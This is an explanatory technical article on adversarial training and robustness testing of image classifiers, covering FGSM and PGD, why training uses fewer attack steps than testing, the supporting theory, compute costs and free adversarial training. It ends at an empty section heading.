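# Attack steps in adversarial training and testing: why training uses fewer, and how the number changes measured robustness

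## Adversarial training, attack steps and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the altered inputs instead of the originals, or alongside them. The algorithm finds each alteration through a short search, in steps. To measure how well the trained model resists such alterations, researchers run the same kind of search again, usually for more steps. Researchers choose the number of steps for both training and testing, and the number used in testing can change the robustness they report.

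### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the image.

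The stated limit is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Work on small colour photographs mostly uses 8/255, so each pixel value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8. All the pictures within that limit form a box around the original, with sides 2ε long. The box is a crude approximation of what people can and can't see, as Zhao (2026) concedes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but it makes the attacker's power explicit and other researchers can reproduce it.

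Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give a typical pair of results for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 93.75% of the unaltered test images and 0.00% of the attacked ones. After adversarial training, the same kind of network correctly classified 82.00% of the unaltered images and 45.80% of the attacked ones. Adversarial training made the network much more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about twelve percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

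Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation in the box causes an error. Checking this exactly is computationally hard for neural networks, so researchers attack the model and count the errors. A successful attack shows that an image is vulnerable, but after a failed one the image may be safe or the search may have missed something. As Zhao puts it, "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness". Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for those test images, and a stronger attack lowers that bound.

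### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the correct label y for the input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this formula:

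$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the perturbation, the condition under "max" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε, and 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution 𝒟. The inner maximisation attacks a given network by holding its weights fixed and searching for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then looks for weights that keep the loss low even on those worst-case inputs. Because the "max" sits inside the "min", the attacker moves after the defender and with full knowledge of the weights.

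Robustness testing involves the same inner maximization problem as adversarial training, but with the model's final weights. Training and testing can therefore use the same algorithm, and it makes sense to compare their numbers of steps.

### One attack step: the fast gradient sign method

Nobody has a practical way to solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, since the loss rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a problem that anyone can solve on paper. Close to the original image the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

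$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \langle g, \delta\rangle, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient g has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. To make the sum ⟨g, δ⟩ as large as the box allows, raise every pixel value whose entry is positive by the full ε, and lower every one whose entry is negative by the full ε:

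$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A pixel with a very slight effect on the loss moves as far as one with a strong effect, because the budget applies to each pixel separately and moving one less would not let the others move more.

The same arithmetic explains how an invisible change can shift a model's score so much. In a purely linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times m, even though no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

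FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but not for a deep network, where the slope of the loss at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the allowed range. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) discourage using FGSM for attack or defence for this reason.

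### Many attack steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take a shorter step, measure the slope again and go on from there. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit the idea to Kurakin and colleagues. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, its name is projected gradient descent, or PGD (a slightly odd name, since the attack climbs the loss):

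$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size α is how far each pixel value moves in one step. If a step takes the image outside the box, the projection Π returns it to the box by clipping each pixel value to the box's limits. For example, if a pixel value started at 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. If it is at 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection reduces 109 to 108. The attack also clips to the legal range of pixel values.

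Each application of this formula is one attack step, which requires one forward and one backward pass through the model. PGD-k is the attack with k steps.

The effect of adding attack steps depends on the step size, which papers set differently. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets α = 2.5ε/T for T steps, so a pixel value can move at most 2.5ε in total, whatever T is. That is slightly more than the 2ε width of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues kept α at 2 for their CIFAR-10 model, with a budget of 8, so seven steps cover at most 14 units and twenty steps cover at most 40. Adding steps therefore makes the path finer in the first paper and longer in the second, so comparing their results requires care.

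With a random start, PGD starts at a random point in the box instead of at the original image. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Kolter and Mądry, explains that this helps in training because the network can otherwise learn a loss that is nearly flat at the exact point where the attack begins and steep just beside it. A restart runs the whole attack again from another random point. Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box, and a single run climbs only one of them.

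### One weight update in adversarial training

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 (budget 8, step size 2, seven steps), one update goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images, say 128, with their correct labels.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
3. Hold the weights fixed. Run the shifted images through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards to the gradient with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel value by 2 in the direction of its sign, then clip. Do this seven times.
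4. Run the finished adversarial images through the network with their original labels. This time work backwards to the gradient with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

Training discards the perturbations after each update because they were made against the old weights, so the attack has to run again for every update. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in random restarts within an update, because each image gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

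Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, even though different weights would have produced a different one. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions, because the gradient of a maximum is then the ordinary gradient evaluated at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, and seven steps of PGD find only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

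Recipes differ in which images they use in step 4. Mądry and colleagues trained on the altered images alone. Goodfellow and colleagues, who had only FGSM to work with, gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on altered images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their method cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test examples also came from FGSM, the one-step attack the model had trained on. Kolter and Mądry warn about this in their tutorial, since a network easily learns to resist whatever attack it trains on. Tests therefore need to use a harder attack than the one used in training.

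### One robustness test

During testing, the weights stay fixed and the attack changes only the pixels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes a complete protocol for small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The attack runs three times on each of the 10,000 test images. Each run starts from a different random point inside the box and takes 20 steps, with α equal to a quarter of ε. Robust accuracy is the fraction of the 10,000 images that the model still labels correctly after every run.

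Durgule's network with ordinary training classified 91.61% of the 10,000 clean images correctly, but none correctly under attack. A network trained against perturbations of up to ε = 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) had 72.98% accuracy under attacks with that budget, and 8.35% when Durgule doubled the test budget to 0.2. A robust accuracy therefore means very little without its budget. The same caution applies to the number of steps, the step size and the restarts, since each changes how thoroughly the attack searches.

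Many researchers also report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with fixed settings, partly so that these choices aren't left to each researcher. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the set as two versions of PGD that need no hand-tuning and two attacks of other kinds, FAB and Square Attack. Public benchmarks also compare models mainly by their accuracy under attack.

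### The smaller number is normally the training number

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with 7 attack steps. Their hardest test used 20 steps with the same step size and budget, and the model scored lower than it did against 7. Nine years later the pattern is much the same. Zhang and colleagues train with 10 steps and test with 20. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses 10 training steps on CIFAR-10 but only 2 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, partly to save computation. Durgule is an exception, using 20 steps for both training and testing.

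Training normally uses fewer attack steps than testing, so a model is trained against a weaker attack than the one it is tested with. This seems strange at first, because the min-max objective requires the worst perturbation in the box, and Mądry and colleagues advised training against the strongest possible adversary.

The other question is how much a reported robust accuracy depends on the number of attack steps used in testing, and at what point further steps stop lowering it. The Kolter and Mądry tutorial trained a small MNIST network with 20 steps and then attacked it with 40, which raised the error rate only from 2.83% to 2.86%. But the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues did lose accuracy when the attack ran longer, and a model with misleading gradients could lose far more.

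## What theory says about stopping an attack early

An attack that stops early may miss an adversarial example. During testing, a miss can only make the model look more robust than it is. During training, the model then learns from an easier image than the min-max objective requires. How much harm this does depends on whether the weight update still goes in a useful direction.

### Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy

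An attack that stays inside the box can err in only one way, by missing an adversarial example that exists. Averaged over the test set, this gives

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of images with a missed adversarial example}$$

This holds for one step, for a thousand steps and for random guessing.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof instead of a search. Zhao describes certificates, which replace the set of outputs the network could produce with a larger, simpler set and check that the correct class scores highest for every output in that set. The share of images that are correctly classified and pass this check is never above the true robust accuracy, but it may be far below, because a loose certificate can fail on a robust image.

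### When a longer attack can report a higher accuracy

Measured accuracy is never higher under a longer attack than under a shorter one if both start at the same point and use the same step size, and the tester counts an attack as successful when any point along its path fools the model. A 20-step run then passes through every point of the 7-step run and thirteen more, so it succeeds on every image where the shorter run does. This guarantee no longer holds if the tester scores only the last point or changes the step size along with the number of steps.

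Suppose an attacker may shift a single pixel by up to 8, the loss rises until the shift is 3.5 and falls after that, and the model errs only for shifts between 3 and 5. With a step size of 4, the attack goes from 0 to 4 and fools the model. At 4 the loss falls as the shift grows, so the next step goes back to 0, and the attack then alternates between the two points. A tester who scores only the last point records an error after one step, a correct answer after two and an error again after three.

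If the tester keeps every success but sets the step size to 8/k for k steps, going from two steps to three raises the measured accuracy on this image. Two steps of 4 pass through 4 and fool the model. Three steps of 2.67 visit 2.67, 5.33 and 2.67 again, so they never land between 3 and 5, where the model fails. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, raise the same concern about training: extra steps may overshoot, so the number of steps is not a reliable measure of how strong a training example is.

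An attack that keeps only the point with the highest loss can discard a point that the model misclassifies. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a three-class model gives 0.34 to the correct label and 0.33 to each of the others, it classifies the point correctly, with a loss of 1.08. If it gives 0.45 to the correct label and 0.50 to a wrong one, it misclassifies the point, but the loss is only 0.80. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to having the attacker maximize the same such loss that the model is trained to minimize, and start from the classification error itself.

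### A worked example

Suppose a perturbation consists of two numbers, d₁ and d₂, each between −1 and 1. The loss is d₁ + 3·d₁·d₂, and the model is wrong when the loss is above 2. The gradient is (1 + 3d₂, 3d₁). The attack starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 1.

| Attack steps | Position | Gradient there | Loss | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | right |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 | right |
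| 2 | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 4 | wrong |

At the start, d₂ has no effect on the loss because d₁ is zero, so the first step changes only d₁. The model therefore passes a one-step test. The second step finds an input that the model gets wrong. The highest loss anywhere in the square is 4.

FGSM misses the maximum in this example because the loss contains the product d₁·d₂. If the loss were d₁ alone, its slope would be the same everywhere and one step would reach the maximum. Most losses lie between these cases. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance and there are n pixel values, a straight-line estimate of the loss is off by at most βnε²/2 anywhere in the box. The estimate can be off by this much at both the true worst point and the point FGSM picks, so FGSM falls short of the maximum by at most βnε². In the example, that bound is 6 and the actual shortfall is 3. Halving the budget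 ε divides the bound by four. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where PGD does.

From some starting points, more steps don't help the attack find an error. From (−0.2, −0.5) it goes straight to the corner (−1, −1), where the loss is exactly 2, and the slope keeps it there however many more steps it takes. A restart could find the error. From (0.5, −0.5) the attack alternates forever between that point and (−0.5, 0.5) because its steps are too large. With steps of 0.25, the same start produces an error on the fourth step.

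### How far the steps can travel

On CIFAR-10, the usual seven training steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 14/255, but the box is 16/255 wide, so a value that starts at one edge can't reach the other even if every step goes the right way. With uniform random starts, one pixel value in eight begins too far away to reach the edge it is moving toward. Eight steps would be enough to cross the box, and the 20-step test can move a value much farther than that.

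The 40 steps of 0.01 in the MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues cover 0.40, which is also less than the width of the box, 0.60 for a budget of 0.3. However, 0.40 is enough for pure black and pure white pixels because they can move in only one direction. Wang and colleagues make the same calculation for steps of ε/6 and find that twelve steps in a constant direction reach the edge of the box from any start.

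An attack must be able to travel far enough, but that alone doesn't make it thorough. In the worked example, one step was long enough to reach the corner (1, 1) from the centre, but the attack missed it because the gradient at the centre gave no direction for d₂.

### Checking whether an attack has finished

A fixed number of steps stops the search whether or not it has found a peak. Wang and colleagues propose a measure of how much is left to do, which they call the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an original image x⁰, a current point x and the gradient g at x, it is

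$$c(x) = \max_{\|x'-x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x'-x,\, g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x-x^0,\, g\rangle$$

FOSC is how much further the loss could rise inside the box if the current slope held everywhere. It is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every pixel value is already at the edge its gradient entry points toward. In the worked example, FOSC is 3 after one step and 0 after two.

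Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on a small CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial training. They sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, and the network's accuracy was lowest in the groups with the lowest FOSC. For 20 single images, FOSC fell towards zero as the steps went on, while the loss levelled off at very different values, so the loss alone couldn't show which attacks had finished. However, FOSC is zero at any local peak, so it can't distinguish one from the true maximum. At the corner (−1, −1) of the worked example, FOSC is zero but the loss is half the true maximum.

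Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism of testing in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. They ran two attacks from AutoAttack for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images, and recorded the step at which each attack found its best value. That step varied widely between images. AutoAttack's default limit mostly ended the search too soon, and even the longer limits were sometimes too short. They conclude that such tests can make models look more robust than they are. However, an attack can fool a model long before it finds its best value, so their timings show that many searches were unfinished but are weaker evidence that the reported accuracies were wrong.

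### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Danskin's theorem is the usual justification for treating the perturbation as a constant in the weight update. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the box at weights θ. The theorem concerns the slope of this maximum. It requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations, a loss that is differentiable in the weights, and a weight gradient that varies continuously with both weights and perturbation. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

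$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} \langle h,\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\rangle$$

where δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, the gradient of φ is just the ordinary weight gradient at that perturbation. The worst perturbation does shift a little as the weights change. But it is already at a maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

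Mądry and colleagues admit two gaps between the theorem and their networks. One is that common components such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, make the loss non-differentiable at some points. They argue that these points make up a negligible share of the space, so training will practically never land on one. Liang and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem that allows some kinds of non-differentiable points.

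The other gap is that PGD finds a local peak of the loss at best. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies within a smaller region around that peak, chosen so that the peak is its highest point. The weight update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This gives up much of the original aim, because the min-max objective covers the whole box. If the attack stops before it reaches a local peak, the region may have to shrink to a single point, and the result is only that training on an image lowers the loss on that image.

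Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images until the loss levelled off. The loss peaks it reached were far apart, but their heights were tightly clustered, with no outliers. If most peaks are almost equally high, it matters little which one a training attack reaches. As they acknowledge, the experiment can't rule out a much higher peak that gradient-based attacks rarely reach. It also tested only attacks that ran until the loss levelled off, not attacks stopped early.

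### A flaw that better attacks do not remove

Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that moving the weights against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the robust loss, provided that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to this corollary. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the robust loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the opposite way. That inference is sound for a smooth function, but a maximum over several perturbations can have a kink, where the loss may rise in both directions.

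Suppose a model has two weights, and perturbations P and Q tie for the highest loss. The weight gradient is (2, 1) at P and (−1, 1) at Q. The attack finds P, and training moves the weights by −η·(2, 1), where η is a small learning rate. To first order, the loss at P falls by 5η and the loss at Q rises by η. Q now has the highest loss, so the robust loss has risen, however small η is. Moving the weights by −η·(0, 1) instead would have lowered both losses by η. The vector (0, 1) is one third of the gradient at P plus two thirds of the gradient at Q.

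Latorre and colleagues built a training method on such mixtures. It collects several adversarial examples for each image and solves for the best combination of their gradients, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Extra attack steps on a single example would not fix the flaw, which remains even when the attack finds an exact maximum.

It is unclear how often this matters in real training. Exact ties are probably rare, but Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of similar height, which suggests that near-ties are common. A near-tie causes the same problem once the weight update is large enough. However, Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still performs better than their new method on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the network's internal values), and that current theory cannot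 explain why. Their counterexample removes a justification for PGD training but does not show that the training fails.

### How a poor attack affects training

Liang and colleagues give a simple example in which an inexact attack stops training while the model is still vulnerable. Their model has one weight θ, the input x′ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the weight gradient is 2. An attack that starts at x′ = 0 never moves, because the slope with respect to the input is zero there. The weight gradient is also zero, so training stops. An attack that starts below zero gets stuck too, because the loss is flat there. More steps don't help in either case, but half of all random starts lie above zero and lead to the worst input.

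Wang and colleagues prove a more encouraging result under stronger assumptions. They assume that the gradients change smoothly, that random batches add only bounded noise, and that the loss is strongly concave inside each box, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. If every training attack reaches a FOSC of at most δ, then over N weight updates

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \Phi(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\Delta}{N}} + \frac{2M^2\delta}{\mu}$$

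Here Φ is the robust loss averaged over the training images, Δ is how far it starts above its minimum, σ² bounds the batch noise, Λ is a smoothness constant, and M bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the image changes. The term with N shrinks as training goes on but the term with δ does not, so the quality of the attack limits how close training is guaranteed to get to a point where the robust loss is flat.

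Under strong concavity, an attack with a FOSC of δ is within √(δ/μ) of the true worst point. The weight gradient there is then off by at most M√(δ/μ), and squaring this error bound gives the floor, up to the factor of two. Halving δ halves the floor, so an imperfect attack can still be useful.

The theorem's weakest part is its assumption of strong concavity, which allows only one peak per box, while Mądry and colleagues found many. The assumption also excludes the worked example above, and even a linear loss. The theorem therefore covers the case in which a short attack is least likely to go wrong. It also doesn't specify a number of steps. It connects training to δ, and the number of steps a given δ requires depends on the network, the image and the step size. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, 2020) analyses how gradient-based attackers converge,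 and finds that early in adversarial training, inputs on a smaller scale give faster convergence and a more regular loss surface.

A perfect attack wouldn't guarantee convergence either. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier and an attacker that take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even though the game has a single equilibrium, in which the classifier is robust. The inner maximisation is easy for a linear classifier, so a weak attack is not the cause. Practical training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

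### Treating the short attack as the opponent

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, take another route. Since no attacker can solve the inner problem exactly, they drop the maximum and train against the algorithm that the attacker really runs. If 𝒜(θ) is the perturbation that T attack steps produce at weights θ, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta f(\theta, \mathcal{A}(\theta)), \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad \nabla_\theta f + D\mathcal{A}(\theta)\,\nabla_\delta f$$

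where f is the loss as a function of weights and perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training uses only ∇_θ f. The added term accounts for how the T-step perturbation would move if the weights changed. It fades as the attack converges, which brings back the situation in Danskin's theorem, and it matters most when the attack stops early.

Fiez and colleagues prove that, for this objective, stochastic gradient descent gets close to a stationary point, where no small change to the weights improves the objective to first order. Reaching accuracy κ takes a number of updates proportional to 1/κ⁴, and the method makes almost steady progress without cycling. The proof doesn't require the loss to be concave, but both the loss and the attack must be smooth. For the attack, this means that a small change in the weights produces only a small change in the perturbation.

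Longer attacks make that condition harder to satisfy. With attack step size α and a loss whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the sensitivity of a T-step attack can be as large as (1 + αL)^T. At αL = 0.1, this is about 2.6 for 10 steps and about 45 for 40. The bound on the number of weight updates grows roughly with the fourth power of the sensitivity, so going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies it by about 90,000. For a concave loss, the sensitivity grows only in proportion to T, and for a strongly concave one it stops growing. These bounds describe the worst case. When Fiez and colleagues measured gradient norms on a trained MNIST network for attacks of 20 to 100 steps, they found nothing like exponential growth. Their theory thus offers a possible reason to prefer short training attacks, but their measurements give it little support.

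They also tested whether training against one attack length improves robustness to others. They trained a small MNIST network for 100 passes over the data against 10 steps of gradient ascent, then attacked it with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps of the same size. Adversarial training made the network more robust than ordinary training did, including against attacks with more steps than the training attack. Including the extra gradient term improved robustness further.

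Unlike PGD, this attack followed the raw gradient without taking signs, and had no projection to keep the perturbation within a budget. Forty steps could therefore produce a much larger perturbation than ten, so comparing them does not separate the effect of a longer search from the effect of a larger change to the image. Fiez and colleagues also tested reducing the step size as the number of steps grew, and came to similar conclusions.

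They left out projection because their theorem does not cover it. Clipping puts a kink in the perturbation as a function of the weights, and they prove that even one projected step can violate the smoothness condition. The sign function is worse because its output jumps when a gradient entry passes through zero. Between jumps, a small change in the weights does not change the path that a sign-based attack takes from a fixed start. The extra term is then zero, so the correction that helped in their experiment would do nothing for standard PGD.

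Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the attack used in the training objective. Suppose the loss in the worked example is a·d₁ + 3·d₁·d₂, where a is a weight that training can change. One attack step from the centre reaches a loss of a, so training against one step pushes a towards zero. At a = 0.1, training appears to have succeeded because the one-step loss is only 0.1, but two steps still reach a loss of 3.1, well above the error threshold of 2. Real networks trained against a single attack step can fail in a similar way, suddenly losing robustness to multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

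## What attack steps cost and how many researchers use

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because updating the weights takes about as much as one attack step. Testing involves no weight updates and usually goes through a smaller set of images once, so each attack step adds far less computation than in training.

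### The arithmetic for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A common schedule trains for 200 epochs, where an epoch is one run through all the training images. Counting one forward and one backward pass of one image as a single pass gives these totals:

| Task | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50,000 × 200 × 1 | 10 million |
| Training with 7 attack steps | 50,000 × 200 × 8 | 80 million |
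| Training with 100 attack steps | 50,000 × 200 × 101 | 1.01 billion |
| Testing with 20 attack steps | 10,000 × 20 | 200,000 |
| Testing with 100 attack steps | 10,000 × 100 | 1 million |
| Testing with 1,000 attack steps | 10,000 × 1,000 | 10 million |

One more attack step adds 10 million passes to training but only 10,000 to a test, because training uses five times as many images and goes through them 200 times. A 1,000-step test takes only an eighth as much compute as training with seven steps.

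Measured training times fit this arithmetic fairly well. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 3, 5 and 10 attack steps, which took 435, 785, 1,140 and 2,027 minutes. Each extra step added about 177 minutes. At that rate, 100 steps would take about twelve and a half days, compared with 34 hours for ten. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with seven steps. That is 6.9 times as long, a little under the predicted eight.

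Whether that takes too long depends on the hardware and on how many models a study needs. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained their baseline network for 200 epochs with ten attack steps in about an hour and a half, on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. With 100 steps, the same run would take about 14 hours, which is manageable for one model. But they trained more than 150 models, and 150 runs in a row would take about three months with 100 steps, compared with nine days with ten.

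Adversarial training is harder on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, and the images are larger. Shafahi and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues trained an ImageNet model against 30 attack steps, using 128 GPUs and 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Long tests can be expensive too

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write that 100 training epochs on ImageNet take as many passes as one test-set evaluation with 1,000 attack steps. This is roughly right, since 100 epochs over 1.28 million training images take 128 million passes, and 1,000 steps on the 100,000 test images take 100 million.

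However, researchers usually evaluate on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, because the test labels are not public. This halves the evaluation to 50 million passes, as many as about 39 epochs of ordinary training. The comparison also assumes that the model is trained without attacks. Adversarial training with two attack steps per update would take 384 million passes over 100 epochs, nearly eight times as many as the evaluation.

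A 1,000-step test also rarely needs all its steps, because an attack can stop once it has fooled the model. On an ImageNet network without adversarial training, Doldo and colleagues found that the median successful attack needed only three steps, yet three widely used attack libraries ran every step anyway.

Doldo and colleagues propose a second stopping rule for images that resist the attack. PGD with a fixed step size has no randomness after its starting point, so each perturbation determines the next. If the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same loop forever, so it can stop there. In the two-number example above, the attack that alternated between two points could have stopped after two steps. This rule gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full attack, and the researchers report that it removes up to 96% of the steps, depending on the model.

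Tests that combine several attacks take more computation. Gowal and colleagues' final test runs two versions of AutoPGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size), each with five restarts of 100 steps, and then MultiTargeted, with ten restarts of 200 steps. That adds up to 3,000 steps per image, or 30 million passes for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 110 million for training the model. The total is lower if the test skips the remaining attacks on images where one has already succeeded.

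### How training spreads its search over epochs

Comparing seven training steps with 20 test steps understates how much searching happens during training. Over 200 epochs, with seven steps from a new random start in each, every training image gets 200 starts and 1,400 attack steps. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test that Mądry and colleagues ran, each image got 20 steps.

The 1,400 steps are not equivalent to one 1,400-step attack, because the weights change during training, which discards each perturbation and retains only its effect on them. Still, if a training attack misses an adversarial example in one epoch, an attack from a different starting point may find it, or a similar one, in the next. A miss during testing is not corrected later, so the reported robust accuracy is too high.

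This helps only when an attack's failure depends on its starting point. If the network's gradients point the attack in the wrong direction from nearly every start, 200 short attacks can all fail for the same reason.

### Free adversarial training

A backward pass can compute the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together. Ordinary adversarial training wastes this, since it uses only the pixel gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient during the update. Shafahi and colleagues use both. Their method has one main setting, m, the number of times it repeats each batch:

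1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation, which is zero at the very beginning.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Move every pixel's perturbation by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the allowed range.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch until it has had m turns.
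6. Go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates the same. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs that each use every batch eight times in a row. The total is 10 million passes, as in ordinary training.

This method saves computation, but it has drawbacks. PGD keeps the weights fixed while it searches for a perturbation, whereas this method updates them after every attack step, so the perturbation is always one update out of date. Each new batch also starts from a perturbation made for different images. Repeating batches can also reduce accuracy on clean images, which Shafahi and colleagues confirmed by training networks with repeated batches and no attack.

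They compared the method with conventional adversarial training on three datasets. The robust accuracies below were measured against 100-step attacks, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.19% | 785 |
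| CIFAR-10, 7 attack steps | 87.25% | 45.29% | 5,418 |
| CIFAR-100, free, m = 8 | 62.13% | 25.58% | 780 |
| CIFAR-100, 7 attack steps | 59.87% | 22.52% | 5,157 |
| ImageNet, free, m = 4 | 60.21% | 31.82% | 3,016 |
| ImageNet, 2 attack steps | 64.13% | 36.32% | 10,435 |

On the CIFAR datasets, free training matched or slightly beat seven-step training in about a seventh of the time. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is less than one percentage point, and the seven-step model was a single network that Mądry and colleagues had published, so I would call that a tie. On ImageNet, conventional training with two steps was 4.5 points more robust than free training but took about three and a half times as long.

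### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

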